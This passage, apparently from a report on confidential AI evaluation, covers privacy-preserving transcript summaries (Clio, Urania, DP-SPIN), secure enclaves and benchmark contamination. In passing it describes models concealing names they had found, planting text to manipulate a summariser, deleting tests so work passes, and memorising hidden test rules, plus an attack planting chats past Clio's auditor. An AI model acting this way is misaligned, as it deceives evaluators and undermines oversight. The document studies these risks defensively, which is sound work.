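In the largest test, reported in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews, each drawing on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. They removed direct identifiers and gave the interviews to 15 model set-ups. The best five identified 47–48% of the people. Three models could identify 15–28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to accuracy. For six of the set-ups, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

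Wen and Li then tried several defences on interviews that models had identified. After they masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still succeeded on 85% of a sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced their success rate from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where a model left the name out of its final answer, the model had already found it.

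An AI test transcript often contains no private information about anyone, so the main risk is that readers recognise the test item. Suppose an evaluator builds a programming task from a real bug in an open-source project. Even without the project's name, the error messages and the order of the model's repairs could lead a reader to the bug report and its public fix, which is the answer to the task. Similarly, a question that an expert adapted from her own research could lead readers to her paper and identify her. The dangerous part of a hazardous prompt is usually the procedure it describes, which a program that looks for names would leave in place.

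### Clio

A summary of many transcripts contains fewer such details than any single one. Anthropic took this approach to study how people use its models, in a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works as follows:

1. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
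3. A standard method called k-means groups similar embeddings into clusters.
4. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. A model acting as privacy auditor reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

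Tamkin and colleagues wrote that differential privacy was difficult to apply because the output was rich text. They combined several imperfect protections. In their tests, their system, Clio, correctly categorised 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has already worked from such summaries. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside groups, including METR, designed studies using Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save. It received cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the conversations themselves.

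The pilot showed that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable". A badly worded question can also lead the model to miscategorise conversations, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. An evaluator can check summaries of her own transcripts against the text, but her readers can't.

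### How well the informal protections hold

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team identified nobody. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy breach, since many unrelated people used the project. For a hidden test built from open-source projects, the same kind of match could reveal an item's source.

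The appendix also explains how readers can recover a count the system has suppressed. If a cluster has 100 conversations, with 70% in the "low frustration" category and 29% in "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". This is differencing again, and a minimum cluster size does not prevent it.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats, added artificial medical conversations as targets, and planted chats of their own to draw a target's details into a published summary. The attack often revealed the target's illness, and the model auditor flagged none of the leaks. In many cases it gave the summary its best privacy rating because the summary contained no names.

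Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would not know when a study was taking place, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the protection then depends on how hard it is to plant chats, not on the system itself.

Strangers can't add transcripts to an evaluator's private test, but the model under test writes most of each transcript. A developer could train the model to include text that manipulates the summariser. This risk matters mainly when the evaluator runs the model herself, since otherwise the developer can record the prompts.

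An evaluator who sets a minimum cluster size should count distinct items rather than transcripts, just as Clio counts distinct accounts. If she ran every item ten times, a cluster of 50 transcripts could describe only five items.

### Urania

Google researchers designed a similar system with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, add noise wherever information from the conversations reaches the published summary:

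1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding represents the summary as numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres, using ε_c of the privacy budget. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster, using ε_size, and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
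4. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster. A model chooses up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200.
5. It counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise using ε_hist, and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. A model writes the cluster's summary from these keywords alone.

The fixed keyword list prevents a rare word in one conversation from reaching the summary. Each conversation contributes at most five keywords, so it can change at most five counts by 1 each. This limits the sensitivity to 5, so the noise on each count has a scale of 5/ε_hist. If an empty cluster passes the size threshold because of noise, the system gives it random keywords so that they do not reveal that it is empty.

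Liu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist

and the δ of the clustering step. Once the centres are fixed, each conversation belongs to one cluster, so all the clusters together use ε_size and ε_hist only once. Writing the summary is post-processing and costs nothing. The proof does not depend on how well any model follows its instructions. A model that ignored a request to leave out private details could make the summaries worse, but could not weaken the guarantee.

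The keyword list has to be either public or differentially private. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues made it from the conversations with a differentially private method, which used a further ε of 1. They also used ε_size = 1 throughout. The table gives the total ε and the share of topics in an informal system's summaries that Urania's summaries also covered.

| Setting | ε_c | ε_hist | Total ε, with the keyword list | Topics covered |
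|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The "high privacy" setting loses most of the topics, even though its total ε of 5 guarantees little privacy. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which places many centres far from any conversation.

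The surviving summaries are often vague. When a user asked how to convert the last character of a file with a command-line script, the informal system's summary mentioned scripting and command-line tasks, while Urania's referred to software development, version control and educational resources. A conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under AI applications and open-source technology.

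A language model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when the judge scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

They also tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100, using the similarity between that conversation and the published summaries. Given one run with the conversation and one without, an attacker would correctly identify the run that included it 58% of the time for the informal system and 53% for Urania at ε = 21, compared with 50% by guessing. The difference is small, and the attack was too simple to reveal much about either system. Annamalai and colleagues' planted chats are a harder test. The attacker's answers were far less reliable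 against Urania at ε = 25 than against Clio, although at ε = 50 some set-ups still leaked reliably.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, not to everything a user wrote. If an evaluator runs each test item once, each item produces one conversation, so the guarantee covers the item. Repeated runs weaken the guarantee for that item, as with other linked records.

### DP-SPIN

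Urania derives its clusters from the data, so they change from one dataset to the next. An evaluator checking whether a new model gives up less often than the last one needs the same categories each time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a method for this, DP-SPIN, which starts from a list of concepts that the publisher fixes without looking at the confidential records.

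A program inside the publisher's system compares each record x with the concepts and divides a total weight of at most 1 among a few of them, three in the main experiments. A transcript that shows two failures equally might add 0.5 to each. If φ(x) is the list of weights for one record, the totals for the whole dataset are

C = Σ φ(x), with ‖φ(x)‖₁ ≤ 1

Adding or removing a record changes the totals by at most 1 in total across all of them, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each one is enough. DP-SPIN then publishes the concepts with the largest noisy totals (ten in the main experiments). Razeghi calls this list the semantic plan.

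A language model turns the plan into prose without seeing any record. A separate program checks that the text mentions only concepts in the plan and that its numbers, comparisons and rankings match the plan. If the text fails, the model tries again, and after a set number of failures the system fills in a template. The check can't detect a plan that describes the records poorly.

DP-SPIN can also protect everything that one user contributed. It adds up the user's weights to get a list U and, if their sum exceeds a limit B, shrinks them all in proportion:

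V = B · U / max(B, ‖U‖₁)

The noise then depends on B, not on how many records the user wrote. An evaluator could treat the expert who wrote 30 questions as the user.

| | Clio | Urania | DP-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the categories | The conversations | The conversations, with noise | A list fixed beforehand |
| What the writing model sees | Answers about individual conversations | Keywords | Concept names and noisy totals |
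| Formal guarantee | None | One conversation | One record or one user |
| Can it describe an unexpected failure? | Yes | Only in words from its keyword list | No |

Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews. At ε = 1, a summary of the complaints listed "incorrect information on credit reports" with moderate support, and identity theft and debt collection with low support. The summary is accurate enough to show what people complain about, but it doesn't describe what happened to anyone.

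He also compared DP-SPIN with his own version of Urania, because Google had not published Urania's code. Most tests used 2,000 records and ε = 1. A language model rated how faithful each summary was to the noisy data behind it. For faithfulness, DP-SPIN averaged 4.7 to 5 out of 5 and the Urania version averaged 3.7 to 4. The Urania version scored as high or higher for insight. Each average covers only three summaries, and a plain noisy count of keywords scored 5 for faithfulness on all three datasets. The ratings do not show whether any summary was faithful to the original records.

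In another experiment, Razeghi added artificial records about one extra concept. The concept rarely appeared in the plan when there were few of these records, and it generally became more likely to appear as their number grew.

### A summary of 2,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 transcripts, one for each hidden item, and wants to report how a model failed. Before the test, she writes a list of 40 labels, including "solved" and "other failure", and a model then gives each transcript one label. Replacing one transcript can change two of the label counts by one each, so the Laplace noise at ε = 1 has scale 2. Each count is therefore off by 2 transcripts on average, or 0.1% of the total.

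She also needs a rule for leaving out labels whose counts may come from noise alone. If she publishes only noisy counts above 12, the chance that any unused label appears is at most about 5%. The rule affects real failures as follows.

| Transcripts that show the failure | Chance that the report mentions it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 20 | 99% |
| 60 or more | Practically 100% |

The report loses almost no information about common failures. If the model gave up early in 400 transcripts and misread error messages in 150, readers will learn both facts, and the count for "solved" gives them the overall score without using more of the privacy budget. But if the model deleted the tests it was supposed to pass, and did so in only three transcripts, the report will almost certainly leave this out. As with other rare failures, the evaluator would have to announce it outside the privacy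 guarantee.

More items would help. If the test had 20,000 items and the model cheated at the same rate, 30 transcripts would show the cheating and the report would almost always mention it. Running the same 2,000 items ten times would not help, because each item could then move the counts ten times as far.

Protecting the experts who wrote the items means losing much more detail. If 80 experts wrote 25 items each and the evaluator limits each expert's total weight to 1, the noise stays the same, but the 2,000 transcripts have a total weight of only 80. A failure spread evenly across the experts then has to occur in 15% of the transcripts, or 300 of them, to reach the threshold of 12.

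Urania would do worse on a test of this size, which would give 13 clusters of about 150 transcripts each. At ε_hist = 1, the largest noise among 200 keyword counts is typically about 23, so a keyword that nobody used could look as common as one that applied to 23 of the 150 transcripts. Private clustering would cause further losses. Urania makes more sense for a company with millions of conversations than for an evaluator with a few thousand transcripts.

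With the fixed list, the evaluator can't name failures she did not foresee. A large count for "other failure" would warn readers that something is missing. She could then read the transcripts and write a new label, but the label may itself reveal a test item, as "confused the two isotopes in the enrichment question" would. It is safer to develop labels on public tests, or on retired items she is willing to expose, and use them in the next evaluation.

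She should test the labelling model there too, for the same reason. During the real evaluation, it has to label each transcript separately, or one transcript could change many labels. Text planted in a transcript to manipulate the model can then change only that transcript's label, which the noise already allows for, so planted text is much less dangerous here than in Clio.

A common finding can be unsafe to publish even after noise is added. If one way of getting around a model's safeguards worked in 300 transcripts, the noisy count would still be fairly accurate, and attackers could learn what to try from a label that described the method. Anthropic's reviewers removed such descriptions from the pilot's clusters by hand. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing broad labels, such as "gave in after repeated requests", or by reporting the method only to the developer.

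### Why no real example can appear

A release with a meaningful privacy guarantee cannot include a real transcript, even though readers often find one example more helpful than a page of counts. As in the earlier example of an evaluator who publishes one random item, δ would have to be at least as large as the chance that the transcript appears. Light editing doesn't help, because the published version would still depend almost entirely on one record.

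She can publish exact words that many transcripts share. Liu and colleagues use a technique called partition selection to build one of their keyword lists, and it would also work for stock phrases. Each transcript may put forward one phrase. The evaluator counts how many transcripts put forward each phrase, adds Laplace noise that never exceeds τ in either direction, and publishes the phrases whose noisy count is above τ, where

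τ = (1/ε) · ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)), rounded up

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, τ is 14. A phrase from 29 or more transcripts always appears, while a phrase from three has about a four in a million chance of appearing. This guarantee covers adding or removing one transcript. The evaluator could use the method to show that a model often writes "I was unable to complete this step" before giving up. But if many prompts contain the same passage and the model repeats it, she could publish that passage too, so she should take phrases only from text that does not copy the prompt.

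### Invented examples

An invented transcript could show readers what a failure looks like, but its safety depends on what its author saw. If a model reads a real transcript and writes a similar one with different details, the new one may still contain much of the original. Wen and Li's 822 interviews were invented this way from facts about real people, and the best models identified almost half of those people.

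A generative model could instead learn from all the transcripts and produce synthetic ones. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) argues that synthetic data is not automatically anonymous, because generators can memorise and reproduce real records, especially unusual ones. Many companies check only that no synthetic record is too close to a real one. Ganev and De Cristofaro consider such checks inadequate and point out that each published score also requires a new calculation on the confidential data. They think training the generator with differential privacy can protect the records adequately. Their argument concerns tables, and long transcripts contain far more detail to protect. A generator trained on only 2,000 transcripts with a small ε would probably learn little about how the evaluated model fails.

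An example written only from the published summary causes no further privacy loss, since it is post-processing. If the summary shows that the model often gave up after an error message, somebody can write a short scene in which this happens. But the scene is not evidence, because the writer has to make up what the model tried beforehand and how it explained itself. Readers may not notice that these parts are invented. In Wen and Li's study, 30 people tried to tell the artificial interviews from real ones and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The evaluator would have to label the scene clearly as fiction.

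It seems better to invent a test item and record how the real model responds to it. Someone who has never seen the hidden test reads the published summary and writes a new, harmless task that might cause the same failure. The evaluator runs the model on this task and publishes the whole transcript. Readers see what the model did, and the transcript reveals nothing about the hidden items beyond what was in the summary. The evaluator should also report how many tasks and attempts it took to get the example, because a failure that appeared once in 50 attempts would otherwise look typical.

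## Secure enclaves and withheld test sets

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a published score, but it does not stop a developer from reading the test items while its model answers them. Prompts that an evaluator sends through the developer's interface reach the developer's computers as plain text before there is a score to add noise to.

Differential privacy provides only *output protection*, which limits what the results reveal. Keeping the items confidential during the test is *input protection*, which a secure enclave can provide. An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

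*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a *mutual privacy problem*, in which the evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and training methods secret. The evaluator wants to hide her prompts and sometimes her scoring method, because developers could build a model just to satisfy it.

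| Arrangement | Can the developer read the prompts? | Can the evaluator copy the model? | Does it limit what scores reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's interface | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a no-logging contract | Yes, but it promises not to keep them | No | No |
| The developer hands over the weights | No | Yes | No |
| A secure enclave | Not if the hardware and software work as intended | Not if they work as intended | Not by itself |
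| Noise added to the scores | Depends on where the model runs | Depends on where the model runs | Yes |

Evaluators already withhold some test items to avoid exposing them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, because running the fully hidden version through a company's interface could have exposed it.

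### How an enclave keeps two sides' secrets

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in detail. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would see only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

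Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data out. Users therefore need *attestation*, signed evidence of what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Users compare these with the hashes of software they have inspected. The signed report must also include a new random number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

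Two parties can then combine data that neither will show the other. For example, two millionaires who want to know who is richer could inspect a short program that compares two balances, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their own. The program returns only the answer and deletes the balances.

An AI test is harder because the developer may want to hide parts of its code as well. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side redact code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Their full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

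1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the test items and the scoring code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks for the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and test to practise on.
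5. Each side uploads its code and confidential material to the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any redactions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

### From five rows to a Google model

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The model and the data stood in for confidential ones. Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds for transferring files and computing. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure when neither was risking confidential material.

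In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations that keep data, models or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces future research and reports no results.

The first tests with real secrets on both sides followed in August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind, which had previously relied on contracts and no-logging rules to protect outside evaluators' prompts. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

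In one of the two evaluations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for harmful content relevant to Singapore.

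The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100, a processor that supports enclaves. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

### Trust and cost

The protection in this pilot was weaker than the full procedure is meant to provide. Google could not rebuild Gemini's software from public components within the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it all against the approved list. Outsiders also could not independently reproduce each build of Google's enclave operating system.

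Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer collude against its users. But here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report, so it controlled much of the system that was supposed to hide the prompts from it. Using a different cloud company and an independent verifier would make the evidence stronger. Users would still have to trust the chip makers, since nobody outside those companies can rebuild the lowest layers of their software, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves.

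Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for their figure of less than 5% computing overhead and report no measurement of their own. Other hardware can be much slower. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) finds that enclaves on processors with special instructions for AI can be more cost-efficient than enclaves on H100s, so the cost depends heavily on the equipment and the workload.

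Memory limits can also affect the score. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave. A less compressed version scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. The more compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave, so compression probably explains most of the gap. With 500 prompts, Laplace noise at ε = 1 would typically have changed the score by only 0.2 points. An H100 avoids the memory problem for models that fit on it, but the largest models need many processors, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves of that size to future work.

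Unlike a contract or noise, an enclave can let users check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the signed result includes hashes of the model, the test and the scoring code, so a developer can't submit a cautious version for testing and sell another.

### Do the double-blind evaluations limit the outputs?

*Double Blind Evals* describes no output protection like that of differential privacy. The procedure adds no noise, does not round the results and sets no limit on how many tests the parties may run. The two sides control the output by approving the code and choosing who receives the results. These controls can stop a program that obviously prints the prompts, but they don't measure how much a series of legitimate scores reveals.

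The paper's overview diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. In the AVERI test, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's full replies, which was sensible because AVERI had supplied the prompts and the replies needed human judgment. The pilot therefore hid the prompts from Google but did not test whether an evaluator can work from aggregate results alone. Trask and colleagues published no scores from either evaluation, so outsiders have no results to analyse for leaks.

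Schnabl and colleagues' design is closer to a noisy release because the scoring code produces a single aggregate result and the enclave publishes it in a public log, though that result is exact rather than noisy.

### How test items reach training data

Evidence of contamination has grown stronger. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence of contamination in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

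The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

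| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from first place to last, and its HumanEval score dropped from 100% to under 4%. The drop probably overstates how much of its original score came from memorization, because the model could surely have solved some of those programming problems without having seen them. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have trained on an item without being able to recite it.

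The study found signs of leaks in later training too. It cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1 wrote out rules from a programming benchmark's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, although the rules were not in its instructions. The previous version never did this. A model might guess some of these rules, but K3.1 kept following one even after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

These leaks involve the text of the tests, which published scores could not have supplied. An exact score on 500 items has 501 possible values, so it carries at most about 9 bits of information, roughly what a computer uses to store one letter. A 500-character prompt takes up a few hundred bits even when well compressed. A developer would need dozens of scores from specially rigged models to learn that much, but could get the whole test from one copy of the file.

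Publishing test items is therefore the most serious route for leaks. It is less clear how often items leak through developers' interfaces. Trask and colleagues warn that contracts and no-logging systems could fail, but they give no example of this happening. Still, anyone who keeps a copy of the prompts has them in full, so this route deserves more attention than scores do.

Some results are inflated even though no test items leaked. In the November study, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of 89 programming tasks but only 68% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. The researchers describe this as consistent with training aimed at a benchmark's style of task. Neither an enclave nor added noise can prevent such training, but new kinds of task can reveal it.

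### Withholding the test set

The simplest defence is not to publish the items. This keeps their wording from the public and from anyone collecting training data on the web, but not from a developer whose interface receives the prompts. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that rules against logging the prompts work only if every researcher at the company who handles the data follows them without error. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network.

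That rule would allow each item to be used only once through a company's interface, which few evaluators could afford. Kaggle, where most of the authors worked, avoids the problem in some contests by having participants hand over their models, which it runs on its own machines without network access. Developers of valuable models are unlikely to agree to this, and an enclave is meant to be a safer way for them to do much the same thing.

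Secrecy prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or checking it for wrong answer keys and badly worded questions. Publishing part of the test helps. Half the items in the FACTS Grounding benchmark are public, so readers can examine them and compare a model's scores on the public and hidden halves. MLCommons has released 1,200 demonstration prompts for AILuminate, which uses more than 24,000 test prompts. Readers can learn from such samples what the hidden items are like, but they still cannot check whether each hidden item is sound.

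Adding noise to the hidden score would hardly affect a comparison between the public and hidden halves of the test set. If each half has 500 items and a model gets half of them right, the difference between the scores has a sampling error of about 3.2 points, and it is still about 3.2 points after adding noise at ε = 1. But noise does little to protect the hidden items themselves, because the main danger is that somebody copies them.

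Descriptions of a withheld test set can also leak information. In a Kaggle contest on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph, and they used it to their advantage. Differential privacy for single records might not have hidden these patterns, which were shared across records.

### Rounding scores or publishing them rarely

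Rounding scores instead of adding noise gives no privacy guarantee. Suppose an evaluator rounds scores on 500 items to whole percentages, and an observer knows that the model got 412 of the other 499 items right. The rounded score will be 83% if the model got the last item right (413 out of 500) and 82% if it didn't (412 out of 500), so the observer learns for certain whether the model got that item right.

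This happens for about one in five possible counts. Rounding shifts the score by about 0.24 points on average, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 shifts it by 0.2 points and never makes the observer certain. Noise is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants to hide individual results, and it leaves the published score about as accurate as rounding does.

Broader grades reveal less information. MLCommons reports AILuminate results on a grading scale. A scale with five grades, for example, would reveal just over 2 bits per result. Readers can't tell which of two models with the same grade did better, or how close a model came to the next grade. If the evaluator added noise at ε = 1 to a count over thousands of items before grading it, the grade would almost never change, so readers would lose practically nothing in exchange for the formal privacy guarantee.

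Publishing scores infrequently limits how much they can reveal in total, and adding noise then barely improves the protection. The drawback is that the public waits longer for information about new models. The limit should also cover scores that only the developer sees. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others, which reports that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published the best. Noise would not correct this kind of selection, and would make the best of the 27 scores depend slightly more on luck.

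### Fresh items

New items protect a test even from a developer who kept all the old ones. LiveBench adds questions from recent news and research papers and keeps the latest ones private. The Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime, so no model can have trained on those problems.

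Evaluators can publish old items once they have replaced them, which gives outsiders more to check than a permanently hidden test does. But replacing items makes comparisons over time less reliable, because a lower score may only mean the new questions are harder. Sculley and colleagues also note that many fields have no steady supply of new material. Somebody has to write new questions about nerve agents, for example, and the evaluator can't safely publish the old ones.

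Noise adds little protection for test items that appear in only one or two scores before publication. It is more useful if the evaluator cannot replace items often and has to reuse them for many models.

### Tiered access

An evaluator can give exact results to a few people instead of giving everyone a less accurate result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information about a company's models and practices. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it under a non-disclosure agreement.

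Everyone else has to trust the people who see the full results, as with rare failures reported through a restricted channel. Brundage and colleagues therefore want rules on auditors' finances and a separate body to check the auditors' work. They also define four levels of audit, based on how much confidence each justifies, and consider the two highest not yet feasible.

Noise is useful only in the public version, and it no longer helps if an official gives a journalist the exact score.

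### Should an enclave add noise?

An enclave and differential privacy protect against different leaks, so an evaluator could use both. If an enclave keeps the developer from copying the prompts, the scores are one of the few remaining ways to learn about them. A developer could rig a model so that its score reveals how many prompts contain a certain word. Noise at ε = 1 would make it hard to tell whether the word appears in one prompt or none, but the developer could still tell thirty prompts from none.

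Drawing the noise inside the enclave would also make it more trustworthy. Readers normally have to take the evaluator's word that she drew it at random and did not pick a draw that favoured one company. If the enclave signed the result, they could check which program drew the noise. A design like Schnabl and colleagues' would need only a small addition to its scoring code to do this.

The privacy budget would be harder to enforce. Schnabl and colleagues' enclaves start with empty memory, so they have no record of earlier releases. Someone could run the same test many times and average out the noise. Their public log could solve this if the enclave had to check it before each run and refuse any run that would exceed the budget, but the log would then have to be complete and hard to tamper with.

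Another of their suggestions is to run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which to trust. This would also conflict with differential privacy, because the privacy losses would add up if each run drew its own noise. Each extra enclave would add a place where a hardware flaw could expose the items in full.

An evaluator could ask a second AI model to check the outputs for leaks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes language models that process several parties' private texts inside an H100 enclave, while a model from a different vendor supervises them as a detector. This could help with written answers, because Laplace noise can't simply be added to text. But a detector can make mistakes, and it doesn't measure how much a long series of harmless-looking outputs reveals.

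An institute that runs a long test once or twice per model and publishes only the overall score has strong reasons not to add noise. The developer learns very little from those scores, and noise makes them harder for others to check, because a second team that reruns the test and gets a slightly different count can't easily tell whether somebody made a mistake. Time spent inspecting the enclave's software or writing new items would probably protect such a test better.

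Adding noise is worthwhile if the enclave becomes a routine service. Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, and they hope to automate most of it. If they succeed, slow approval would no longer limit the number of scores, and the service would need a cap on submissions or a privacy budget.
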